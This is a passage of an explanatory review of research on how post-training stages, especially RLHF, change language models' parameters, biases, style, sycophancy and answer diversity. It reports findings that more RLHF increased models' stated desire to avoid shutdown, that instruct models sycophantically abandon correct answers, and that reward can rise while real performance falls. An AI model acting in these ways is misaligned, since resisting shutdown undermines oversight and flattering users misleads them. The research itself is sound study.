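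Numerical precision may explain part of the gap. Mukherjee and colleagues compared parameters saved in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values in this format are about 0.00012 apart. Training programs usually keep a more precise copy of each parameter and round it when they save the model. If a parameter starts at one of these bfloat16 values and moves by 0.00003, rounding returns it to the value where it started.

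Rounding hides more of the change when the learning rate is low. Common optimisers move a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each update. At 0.000001, a typical rate for reinforcement learning, a parameter near 0.02 needs about 60 updates in the same direction before its saved value changes. At 0.00005, the rate Bai and colleagues used for SFT, it needs two updates.

The threshold for counting a change matters less. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. This affects only parameters smaller than about 0.002, because larger bfloat16 values are already more than 0.00001 apart. Using more precise copies of the parameters, or counting every difference however small, could still give a far higher count.

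The figures from Bai and colleagues also need caution, and are weaker evidence than the comparison across ten models. The learning rate for SFT was fifty times that for reinforcement learning, yet they report that 97.83 per cent of parameters changed under one form of SFT and 97.81 per cent under reinforcement learning, with total changes within about 1 per cent of each other. Some other difference from the base model's file that the trained models shared, such as a change of format, would explain the close match. The paper also gives the number of changed parameters as 1.44 billion, which is about a tenth of the model rather than 98 per cent and is probably a misprint for 14.4 billion.

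Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to the training data. A model needs little adjustment to learn from text it was already likely to write. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91 per cent of the parameters unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers, without SFT on similar data first, left less than 8 per cent unchanged. The KL penalty made almost no difference, as 69.8 per cent of parameters stayed the same with it and 68.8 per cent without it. They do not list the learning rate among the factors they tested, so rounding may still be part of the explanation.

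The number of changed parameters also does not reliably indicate how much training a model received. In one reinforcement learning run for reasoning, the share of unchanged parameters fell at first and then levelled off at about 80 per cent. R1-Zero trained for more than twenty times as many steps, and 86 per cent of its parameters stayed the same. A small share of changed parameters does not necessarily mean a small effect. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs, updating only the parameters that had changed the first time. Both runs produced nearly the same parameters as the originals and slightly better average test scores. These results provide little direct evidence about RLHF in the narrow sense, because six of the ten models used DPO or similar direct methods and the other four used reinforcement learning for mathematics or reasoning.

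### Does behaviour follow the dose?

To test the effect of more RLHF, researchers can save checkpoints during one run, which differ only in their number of RLHF steps, and ask each the same questions. Perez and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), for models of up to 52 billion parameters and up to 1,000 RLHF steps. More RLHF made the models express stronger political views, for instance on gun rights and immigration, and a greater desire to avoid being shut down. Larger models were more sycophantic, meaning they repeated the user's stated views more often, but the number of RLHF steps made little difference to sycophancy, even compared with no RLHF at all.

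Later work suggests why the sycophancy curve was flat. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that every base model tested already deferred to claims in the prompt, but that abandoning an answer when the user objected appeared mostly after post-training. Perez and colleagues had put the user's opinion in the prompt, so they mainly measured the deference that base models already show. Instruction tuning, a form of SFT, can also strengthen this deference. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports that Flan-PaLM-8B, which had instruction tuning but no RLHF, repeated the user's opinion 26 per cent more often than its base model.

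Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) compared training stages in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, although the title suggests that they varied the amount of RLHF. They trained three Pythia models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama-7B on about 100,000 examples from Anthropic's dataset of preferences for helpful and harmless answers. They tested each model before this training, after SFT, and after either RLHF with PPO or DPO, both of which started from the same SFT model.

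| Area | Test | Result after PPO or DPO | Where the change arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Continuing provocative sentences | No clear change | SFT raised it slightly, then PPO and DPO lowered it |
| Stereotypes | Agreeing with biased statements | Worse, from below 0.4 to above 0.8 on a scale of 0 to 1 | Mostly SFT |
| Ethics | Recognising that an action is wrong | Better, with failures down from 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) or 40.3% (DPO) | SFT, then PPO or DPO |
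| Truthfulness | Multiple-choice questions that invite common errors | Worse, with accuracy down by 25% on average | Mostly SFT |
| Privacy | Keeping personal details secret on request | Worse, with leaks up by 12% on average | Mostly PPO and DPO |

Li and colleagues suggest that training on helpfulness makes a model more willing to agree with users, which would explain why it accepts biased statements. The study covers a single dataset and models that are small by current standards, and it does not vary the amount of preference training.

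The results also depended on the version of the experiment. The 2024 version, *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024), scored the ethics test by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first word, while the 2025 version used the model's written answer. In the 2024 version, DPO raised the largest Pythia model's failure rate on this test from 37.8 to 53.9 per cent, whereas the 2025 version found an improvement on average. DPO also cut privacy leaks in the 2.8-billion-parameter model from 82.4 to 16.5 per cent in 2024, but the 2025 version reports that leaks rose. The training runs probably also differed, because PPO increased toxicity in the two largest models in 2024 but had no clear effect in 2025, although both versions describe the same toxicity test.

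Few studies have since followed opinions or habits across the checkpoints of one preference-training run. Developers more often track rewards and test scores, which do not always improve together. When Guo and colleagues trained a model against their reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest, fell. This resembles the rise and fall in quality that Gao and colleagues measured. The effect of further training can therefore reverse within a run, even when the reward model, prompts and settings stay the same. The number of RLHF steps is an even weaker guide to how two models' behaviour will differ, because their reward models may reward opposite behaviours.

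## Which habits and biases come from pretraining, and which from later training?

Researchers can find traces of most of an instruct model's habits in its base model. Pretraining seems to supply a model's associations and the direction of many of its biases. Post-training has more influence on the form of its answers and on how easily a remark in the prompt can sway them. Where studies separate the stages, much of that influence comes from SFT. Almost all of the evidence comes from comparing a base model with an instruct model, or from isolating SFT or DPO, so very little of it is about RLHF in the narrow sense.

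### Style

In 2023 Lin and colleagues compared tuned models with their base models token by token. In their token-shift method, the tuned model first writes an answer. For each token in that answer, a program gives the base model the prompt and the preceding tokens, then checks how the base model ranks the tuned model's choice. At most positions the two models have the same first choice, and the disagreements are mainly about stylistic words, such as openings, connectives and the numbers that begin a list.

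*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model family. It compared the base models with Llama 2 Chat, which had been through both SFT and RLHF. One example is a school problem about the cost of several dozen pastries. The base model added up the three prices per dozen and ignored the quantities. The Chat model began "To find the total cost", used a numbered list to multiply each price by the number of dozens, and reached the right total of $694. Its answer is well over 100 tokens long, but the two models' first choice of token differed at only 15 positions. At the first of these, the base model would have started a heading instead of writing "To".

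A small number of shifts can still change behaviour a lot, because early tokens influence everything that follows, and the two models' probabilities differed most over roughly the first ten tokens of an answer. The base model predicts each token from the tuned model's answer so far, so after "To find the total cost" it is continuing a worked solution that it would not have started.

To find out how much of the improvement was a matter of style, Chen, Perin and colleagues changed only the last layer of the base model, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible token. They trained this layer to match the Chat model's probabilities and left all the other layers alone. They also tried putting a few well-styled examples in the base model's prompt, a technique from Lin and colleagues. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model were:

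| Test | Base | Base with examples | Base with new last layer | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, correct | 3.7% | 4.9% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| Questions that invite common errors, true and informative | 34% | 41% | 66% | 68% |
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Harm score on dangerous requests (lower is better) | 3.84 | 1.29 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The new layer accounted for about half of the gain in mathematics and nearly all of the gain in truthfulness. With the 13-billion-parameter model, it recovered about two-thirds of the truthfulness gain. On the pastry problem, the base model with the new layer set out the right steps but made an arithmetic error that the Chat model did not, and got $894. A better layout can therefore improve a model's reasoning, but it does not account for everything that post-training added.

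"Superficial" here describes where the change is, not how large it is. The last layer of the smaller model has about 131 million parameters, enough to learn more than punctuation and connectives. Teaching a model to write like an assistant also doesn't automatically make it safe. When Chen, Perin and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully chosen instructions and answers, its harm score rose from 3.84 to 4.63. Llama 2 predates long RLVR runs, so style may account for a smaller share of the gains in current reasoning models.

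### Em dashes

Many readers treat frequent em dashes as a sign of AI writing. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve instruct models from five companies for 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics and counted the em dashes. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used 10.62 per 1,000 words, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.09 and DeepSeek V3 used 6.95. Meta's Llama models used none, but the base version of one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, used 0.49 per 1,000 words.

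Freeburg attributes the em dash habit to Markdown, a way of formatting plain text with symbols such as asterisks and hyphens, which is common on the technical websites in pretraining data. On this account, models learn to mark structure with dashes in pretraining, and RLHF then strengthens or removes the tendency. When Freeburg told the models to write plain prose without Markdown, headings and bullet points almost vanished, but GPT-4.1 still used 9.1 em dashes per 1,000 words. The rate ranged from 0.33 to 17.12 in the eight published essays Freeburg used as a human baseline. But the em dash is not a Markdown symbol, and models could also have learned it from books and journalism.

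Freeburg concludes that RLHF "is the variable that determines the outcome", but the evidence is a single pair of models. Ten essays of 1,000 words would contain about five em dashes at the base model's rate, too few to estimate that rate reliably. The zero for the instruct model is more reliable, because the Llama models produced no em dashes in tens of thousands of words. If the true average were five per ten essays and em dashes occurred independently, less than 1 per cent of such samples would contain none. Post-training therefore probably did remove a weak habit from Llama. But the comparison covers all of Llama's post-training, including SFT, so it cannot show which stage was responsible.

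The claim is weaker still for OpenAI. Freeburg had no base version of GPT-4.1, so how often the model used em dashes before post-training is unknown. It may have used few, or it may already have used ten per 1,000 words, well within the range of the human essays. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has acknowledged that the company adjusted ChatGPT's use of em dashes in response to users. Developers can therefore change the habit deliberately, but this does not show where it came from.

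### Sycophancy

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether sycophancy exists before post-training. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that most base models almost never follow a misleading cue. They prepared two versions of each multiple-choice question, one with a cue pointing to a wrong answer. Some cues were suggestions from the user, such as "I've grown to believe that C is the answer". Others were an irrelevant fact or argument, worked examples with wrong answers, or an invented earlier turn in which the assistant had already chosen the wrong letter.

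A model "flipped" if it answered correctly without the cue and chose the suggested letter with it. The percentages below are the share of flips among the cases where the model either flipped or kept the right answer, calculated from the study's counts:

| Model | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3% (11 of 3,173) | 47% (5,953 of 12,686) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.6% (62 of 3,987) | 32% (5,222 of 16,458) |
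| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 6.6% (95 of 1,437) | 50% (5,626 of 11,290) |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7.6% (280 of 3,707) | 65% (7,146 of 11,046) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54% (5,580 of 10,248) | 24% (3,677 of 15,583) |

In OLMo 2's intermediate checkpoints, the increase had appeared by the end of SFT. The base model flipped on 5.3 per cent of the questions it had answered correctly without a cue, and after SFT the figure was 57.7 per cent. Gupta and colleagues also found a pattern in the model's internal activity that separated flips from correct answers. The pattern after SFT closely resembled the one in the finished model and predicted flips about as well, so DPO and RLVR seem to have changed it little. This is one series of checkpoints from one developer, and post-training can also reduce the problem, since Qwen's instruct model flipped less often than its base model. Alibaba used earlier instruct models to filter Qwen2.5's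 pretraining data and to write some of it, which may be why its base model behaves like a post-trained one, but Gupta and colleagues could not test this explanation.

The low rates for the other base models may partly reflect the test's format. Every prompt ended with an instruction to answer with a single letter, and base models have had little training in following instructions. The Llama base model had only a quarter as many usable cases as its instruct version. A model that chose the same letter regardless of the prompt would be right on about a quarter of four-choice questions and would never change its answer, so it would appear resistant to suggestion. Gupta and colleagues note that most of the base models rarely gave a readable letter when the prompt contained a misleading argument.

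Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. They ran the model on each question twice, first with a user's wrong opinion in the prompt and then without it. They then replaced a single head's output in the first run with its output from the second, and measured how far the model moved back towards the right answer. A score of 0 meant the replacement had no effect, and 1 meant it fully restored the preference the model had without the user's opinion.

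In the instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the user's opinion began to influence the final token position at around layer 12, but an answer started to emerge only at layer 17. A few attention heads in the earlier layers carried most of the opinion's influence. Chen, Ying and colleagues selected questions on which the model always adopted the user's opinion, and replacing the output of four heads reduced its agreement from 100 to 13.5 per cent.

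Most of these heads already did the same job in the base model, and seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same in both versions. The instruct model's ten strongest early heads had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. The later heads, which retrieve the answer, hardly changed, with averages of 0.118 and 0.117. Post-training strengthened an existing route by which an opinion reaches the answer.

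The doubling probably overstates the change, because heads picked for being strongest in one model tend to look weaker in the other. Across all the early heads, effects were about a third larger in the instruct model than in the base model. Selection cannot explain the whole difference, however, since the strongest late heads showed no similar gap. The score also measures each head's share of the total shift towards the user's opinion, so a higher score could mean that the same influence had become concentrated in fewer heads.

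The two studies are compatible, partly because they gave the base models different prompts. Chen, Ying and colleagues wrote theirs as ordinary text that stated "The answer is (B)" and then ended with "The answer is (", which makes a text predictor likely to repeat the letter. They also analysed only questions on which the model had given in to the stated opinion, so their results show how a base model follows an opinion but not how often.

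The study by Gupta and colleagues contains a trace of the same mechanism. They tested whether a base model's internal activity could predict on which questions the instruct model would change its answer, using a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. When the user had explicitly suggested an answer, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.54 for the same questions without the suggestion. For five other kinds of cue, the average was 0.54 with the cue and 0.52 without it. Base models' internal activity therefore reflects an explicit opinion, even if it seldom changes their answers, but barely reflects the other cues.

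A modest increase in an opinion's influence can also make a model change many more of its answers, because the model changes an answer only when the opinion outweighs its preference for the right one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the right answer leads by 3 points on average and the leads follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An opinion that adds 1.5 points to a wrong answer would flip about 7 per cent of answers, while one that adds 3 points would flip half. A mechanism can therefore exist in a base model but rarely affect what it says.

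Yao and colleagues found that models gave in to objections mostly after post-training, so this habit may have a different origin from following an opinion in the question. Chen, Ying and colleagues found that "Are you sure?" engaged a largely different set of attention heads in the instruct version of Llama, several of which seemed to suppress the model's original answer. They did not look for those heads in the base model, so it is unclear whether post-training created or strengthened them.

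### Cognitive biases

Language models make many of the same predictable errors of judgement as people, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Comparing a base model with its tuned version often suggests that fine-tuning causes these errors. But the comparison cannot show whether the fine-tuning data taught the bias or whether the base model already had it in a hidden form that any instruction data would have brought out.

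To separate the effects of pretraining and finetuning, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, took two base models, OLMo-7B from Ai2 and T5-11B from Google, and fine-tuned each on both its usual instruction dataset and the other's. The datasets were Tülu 2 for OLMo and Flan for T5. They call this design cross-tuning, and they repeated every combination with three random seeds. Models fine-tuned on the same data should resemble each other if the data determine a bias, while models with the same base should resemble each other if pretraining does.

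The swap also avoids a weakness of before-and-after tests, which is that a base model may score close to zero on a bias test because it handles the questions badly. All the models in this comparison had learned to follow instructions. The repeated seeds also show how much biases vary by chance, which can't be measured with a single pair of models.

Itzhak and colleagues tested 32 biases. For each, they compared a model's answers to a neutral question with its answers to a version containing something that might mislead it. In the test for anchoring, for instance, the neutral version asks what percentage to allocate to some purpose, and the other first asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 74 per cent. A positive score means that the model showed the typical human bias, and a negative score means that it leaned the other way. The developers' original models gave these scores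 on three of the tests:

| Bias | OLMo base | OLMo tuned | T5 base | T5 tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring a certain gain over a gamble | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Judging valid arguments by whether the conclusion is believable | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Judging invalid arguments the same way | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

On the first two tests, fine-tuning brought out the biases, but the base model largely determined their direction. Fine-tuning moved OLMo and T5 in opposite directions, and when Itzhak and colleagues swapped the datasets, most of the OLMo models still had negative scores and most of the T5 models still had positive ones. A before-and-after comparison alone would make fine-tuning look responsible for every bias in the table, because all the base scores are close to zero.

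The wider set of biases followed the same pattern less clearly. Itzhak and colleagues measured how well the models formed groups, on a scale where 0 means no grouping and 1 means perfectly separate groups. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. The base model therefore mattered more than the instruction data, but 0.104 is a low score. The average distance was 1.18 between two models with the same base and 1.33 between two with different bases. Much of the variation came from other sources, including the random seed.

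T5 and OLMo differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining data, and any of these could explain the grouping attributed to pretraining. To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. This may have limited how much the fine-tuning could change. They found the same grouping in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had fully fine-tuned on Tülu 2 or ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, so LoRA is probably not the main explanation.

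Both experiments tested only SFT, without preference training, and used general instruction datasets that were not designed to change cognitive biases. The result shows that ordinary instruction data leave much of a model's pattern of biases in place, but training aimed at a particular bias might have a larger effect.

### Social stereotypes

Stereotypes appear much earlier in training. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, followed them through more than 780 checkpoints, mostly from the OLMo 2 and Pythia families. One of their tests, CrowS-Pairs, contains 1,677 pairs of sentences that differ in a few words, such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, adjusted for length. A model with no overall preference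 would score 50. The scores for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model were:

| Checkpoint | Stereotyped sentence preferred |
|---|---|
| Before training | 46.1% |
| Pretraining, step 10,000 | 54.9% |
| Pretraining, step 130,000 | 58.1% |
| End of pretraining | 59.7% |
| End of midtraining | 59.8% |
| After SFT | 59.1% |
| After DPO | 59.9% |
| After RLVR | 59.7% |

Most of the rise came in the first 7 per cent of pretraining, while the model was also learning basic language skills. Each later stage changed the score by less than a point. For comparison, the final scores of ten Pythia models that differed only in their random seed had a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Some changes in individual categories offset each other in the overall score. Between the end of midtraining and the finished model, the score for race fell from 60.0 to 56.3 per cent, while the score for nationality rose from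 53.2 to 57.9.

Yahia and colleagues attribute the early rise to patterns in the pretraining text. Models tended to prefer a stereotype more strongly the more often its words appeared near each other in samples of that text, and this correlation emerged within the first few thousand training steps. The associations also kept much the same internal form between the base and instruct models. In three model families, Yahia and colleagues added noise to hide the group named in a sentence, then restored the lost information with internal activity copied from another model. Copying between the base and instruct models, in either direction, restored the preference about as well as using the model's own activity.

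CrowS-Pairs measures the probability a model assigns to a sentence as plain text, which may differ from what it expresses in its replies to users. SFT may leave an association between words almost unchanged and still produce the sharp rise in agreement with biased statements that Li and colleagues found. An unchanged CrowS-Pairs score is good evidence that a stereotype has survived, but it cannot show how often the model will express that stereotype in conversation.

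The stages after SFT in this study were DPO and RLVR, so the study did not test reinforcement learning against a reward model. Most of the work on internal mechanisms also used models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

### Values and social norms

When two values conflict, post-training can change which one a model favours, but the direction of the change differs between model families. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) asked models to choose between following a local custom and allowing a person's conflicting preference. In one case, a guest in India wants to start eating while the food is hot, although guests there often wait for the host. The full benchmark contains 318,720 such cases, which vary the country, age and gender of the people involved.

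Post-training moved Llama 3.1 8B strongly towards personal preference and Qwen3-4B slightly the same way. It moved DeepSeek 7B and Mistral 7B towards the custom, with the larger shift in Mistral. When the prompt did not ask for a balance between the two, the instruct version of Mistral allowed the personal preference in only 0.02 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent for Llama. The direction of each shift is more informative than these percentages, which depend heavily on the test. In a separate analysis of the effect of mentioning age and gender, the same Llama model allowed the preference in 74 to 78 per cent of cases.

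Borah and colleagues looked for an explanation in the developers' published descriptions. Meta says it trained Llama with SFT and RLHF to be helpful and safe, which might encourage the model to respect an individual's wishes. The developers of Mistral and DeepSeek mention instruction tuning but say little about human preferences. Borah and colleagues stress that the link is only a correlation. OLMo 2 went through DPO as well as SFT and still moved towards custom, so preference training does not always favour personal choice.

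The comparison covers all of post-training, so it cannot show whether SFT or preference training caused a shift. Unlike Itzhak and colleagues, Borah and colleagues did not swap datasets between base models, so Mistral may have moved towards custom because of its instruction data, or because its base model would have moved that way with almost any data. The results do rule out the idea that post-training gives every model the same set of values.

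### What each stage governs

Itzhak and colleagues trace biases mainly to pretraining, while Gupta and colleagues conclude that post-training largely shapes a model's susceptibility to cues. But Gupta and colleagues asked how often a model shows a bias before and after post-training, whereas Itzhak and colleagues asked why tuned models differ in their biases. A bias can be almost invisible in a base model, appear after SFT and still take its direction from pretraining, as the scores for OLMo and T5 show.

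The evidence for pretraining's influence is strongest for associations between words, such as stereotypes, which form early and barely change through SFT, DPO and RLVR. Pretraining also influences the direction of cognitive biases, but less strongly. Of the training stages, SFT has the best-supported influence on whether a model follows a cue in the prompt, though the stage-by-stage evidence comes mainly from OLMo 2. Style and the balance between competing values clearly change during post-training, but the comparisons do not show at which stage.

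RLHF in the narrow sense is the hardest stage to assess. Llama 2 Chat went through both SFT and RLHF, and the stage-by-stage results for OLMo 2 come from DPO and RLVR. Those results may not carry over to training with a reward model, particularly if the people or AI judges whose ratings trained it favoured agreement. The clearest evidence is still Li and colleagues' comparison of small models before and after PPO.

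## Does RLHF narrow a model's answers and distort its confidence?

Instruct models usually give less varied answers than their base models. In the extreme case, called mode collapse, a model keeps giving nearly the same answer. Researchers have suspected RLHF of causing mode collapse since a 2022 dispute over OpenAI's text-davinci-002. Experiments that isolate RLHF in the narrow sense find that it reduces variety, but SFT often reduces it more. Post-training can also leave a model overconfident and worse at predicting people's choices, though the evidence for both effects doesn't separate RLHF from the other stages.

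### Why a coin keeps landing heads

A model's answer to "Flip a coin" depends on its probabilities for "heads" and "tails", and on a setting called temperature. Temperatures below 1 increase the probability of the likelier answer, and temperatures above 1 make the two probabilities more even. In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024), Llama 3 answered heads in all 660 trials at temperatures from 0 to 1. People have a weaker bias towards heads, with which they begin more than 80 per cent of the series of coin flips they make up.

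Pretraining gives a model a reason to spread its probability. If 60 per cent of the coin flips in the training text came up heads, the model minimises its loss by giving heads a probability of 60 per cent. Reward maximisation has no such effect. If p is the probability of heads, the average reward is

p × r(heads) + (1 − p) × r(tails)

This is linear in p, so unless the two rewards are exactly equal, the best value of p is 0 or 1. A reward model also scores one answer at a time, and neither "heads" nor "tails" is random on its own, so its scores cannot favour an even split.

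The KL penalty softens this pressure by limiting the shift in log-odds to the difference in reward divided by β. If the reference model outputs heads 60 per cent of the time and the reward model scores heads 0.1 higher than tails, heads rises to 80 per cent with β at 0.1 and to 99.6 per cent with β at 0.02. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude from this relationship that collapse often follows from the objective itself, whatever algorithm optimises it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that the penalty only opposes the pressure towards collapse and needs careful tuning.

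If both sides earn the same reward, the coin stays at 60 to 40 for any β. To make them equally likely, tails would need a reward higher by β × ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41β. GX-Chen and colleagues use this idea in MARA, a method that raises the reward of good answers that the reference model rarely gives. In their experiments, it increased diversity without lowering quality.

To measure the narrowing without sampling error, Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the probability that open-weight models gave to every number when asked for a random integer. Post-training made the distribution less even in all 15 pairs of base and instruct models with usable answers. Ansari measured this by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make the distribution even. For numbers from 1 to 30, this distance rose from 0.135 to 0.966 in Google's Gemma 3 4B. When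 Ansari began the model's reply with "Answer:", it chose 17 with near certainty.

Some of this behaviour was already present in the base models in a weaker form. They gave the lowest and highest numbers in the range only 30 to 60 per cent as often as the average number between them, and the instruct models almost never gave them. The instruct models also largely avoided multiples of 10, which the base models did not. This may be partly because their answers are so concentrated, since a model that nearly always answers 17 has little probability left for any other number. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it does not show how much RLHF contributed.

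### RLHF compared with SFT

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, tested RLHF in the narrow sense. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA base model to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT on human-written summaries and then with PPO against a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons. They also tried best-of-n, choosing from 16 of the SFT model's summaries. GPT-4 judged the results against reference summaries for both Reddit posts and news articles, which the training had not covered.

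Best-of-16 produced the best summaries on both kinds of text, followed by RLHF and then SFT. All three methods did worse on news, by similar amounts. Kirk and colleagues also compared instruction-following models from an earlier project, AlpacaFarm. RLHF did best in that comparison, and its performance dropped much less than SFT's on the least familiar test, a set of requests with several steps. RLHF's advantage in generalisation therefore appeared mainly when the new task was very different from the training data.

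To measure variety, they sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1. RLHF's summaries of the same post were much more alike than SFT's, in both wording and meaning. A third measure, based on how often the summaries contradicted one another, showed no meaningful difference. RLHF's summaries of different posts were also somewhat more alike. Best-of-16 used the same reward model but did not show this effect in wording or meaning, so the reinforcement learning itself must have contributed to it.

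This result may not extend to longer answers. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in diversity in initial tests on the instruction-following models, but they attributed this to their diversity measures, which were designed for short texts.

Strengthening the KL penalty by raising β lowered the quality of the summaries, as expected, but also made summaries of the same post less varied. In theory, the optimal policy under a large enough β would recover the SFT model's variety, so these runs must not have reached the optimum.

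### Raters' taste for typical text

The scores themselves may favour common answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, even when a less usual answer is just as good. They call this typicality bias, and use the base model's probability for an answer as a measure of how typical it is. Leaving out a noise term, their model of the reward is

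r(y) = r_true(y) + α × ln p₀(y)

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the equation for the optimum gives

p*(y) ∝ p₀(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Among equally useful answers the last factor is the same, so only p₀(y)^γ matters. Any α above zero makes γ greater than 1, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. Suppose α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, so that γ is 6. A coin that the reference model calls heads 60 per cent of the time then comes up heads 92 per cent of the time, although neither side is more useful. More comparisons would not remove the effect, because the reward model would be learning the raters' preferences correctly.

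Zhang and colleagues tested the hypothesis on HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base as the measure of typicality and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with a margin of 0.07.

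The test is better evidence that the bias exists than of how large it is. Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or completeness, and the clearer one may also be more typical, so part of the measured bias may be a preference for clarity. Zhang and colleagues also measured typicality per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so their α can't be used directly in the formula to predict how much the range of 200-token answers will narrow.

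Their remedy needs no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of one joke. Across poems, stories and jokes, this "verbalized sampling" produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did. Human raters also found the jokes more varied, scoring their variety at 3.01 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.83 for direct requests. When asked directly to name a US state, models kept repeating a few, such as California and Texas. The probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet wrote out for the states were close to their frequencies in a pretraining dataset, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

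Asking for several answers may matter more than asking for their probabilities. A request for several jokes without probabilities scored 2.93 for variety, almost as high as the full method. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as a plain request for all the answers, and sometimes worse. With GPT-4o, the plain request reached 92.8 per cent coverage within 100 answers on a set of simple questions, against 87.2 per cent when the same prompt also asked for probabilities. With either prompt, a finished model can still produce many answers that it seldom gives when asked for one.

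### Which stage removes the variety?

SFT uses no ratings, so typicality bias in ratings cannot directly explain a loss of diversity at that stage. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems from the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 after different stages of training. The score was 45.4 per cent for the base model, 20.8 after SFT and 10.8 after DPO. It fell by more than twice as many points during SFT as during DPO, although each stage roughly halved it.

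The training data influence where the loss occurs. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, sampling 16 answers to each prompt and measuring how much they differed in meaning. The Think version learned to reason at length from examples written by two other models. The Instruct version started from the Think version after SFT, then had a further round of SFT on data from a wider range of sources. RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to RLVR. The table gives the share of the base model's diversity that remained after each stage:

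| Version | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | 93% |

Broader data restored some of the variety lost in the first round of SFT, but DPO then removed most of it again. DPO hardly changed the Think version, which had little variety left. These reinforcement learning stages used RLVR without a KL penalty, so the figures don't directly measure the effect of RLHF. They show that reinforcement learning need not cause a large loss of variety. However, RL-Zero's answers were varied but much lower in quality. For example, its accuracy on school mathematics was at most 61 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for Think.

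*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) compared PPO and DPO by measuring the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each point in an answer. In a public set of checkpoints trained with each method, SFT caused the largest drop on a story-writing task, and PPO and DPO caused similar further drops. This is one of the few pieces of evidence that DPO results carry over to RLHF in the narrow sense. The share due to SFT varies between models. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, SFT cut the branching factor by 42.3 per cent and DPO by 20.5 per cent. In the 13-billion-parameter model, SFT cut it by 14.9 per cent and DPO by 25.6 per cent.

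Models' ability to choose at random declines more steadily. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to pick options with given probabilities, such as 70 per cent A and 30 per cent B, and compared 200 answers with the target. For OLMo 2, the total variation distance from the target was 0.236 in the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. RLHF is not necessary for the effect, since the distance also rose from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B v0.3, whose developers describe SFT but no RLHF.

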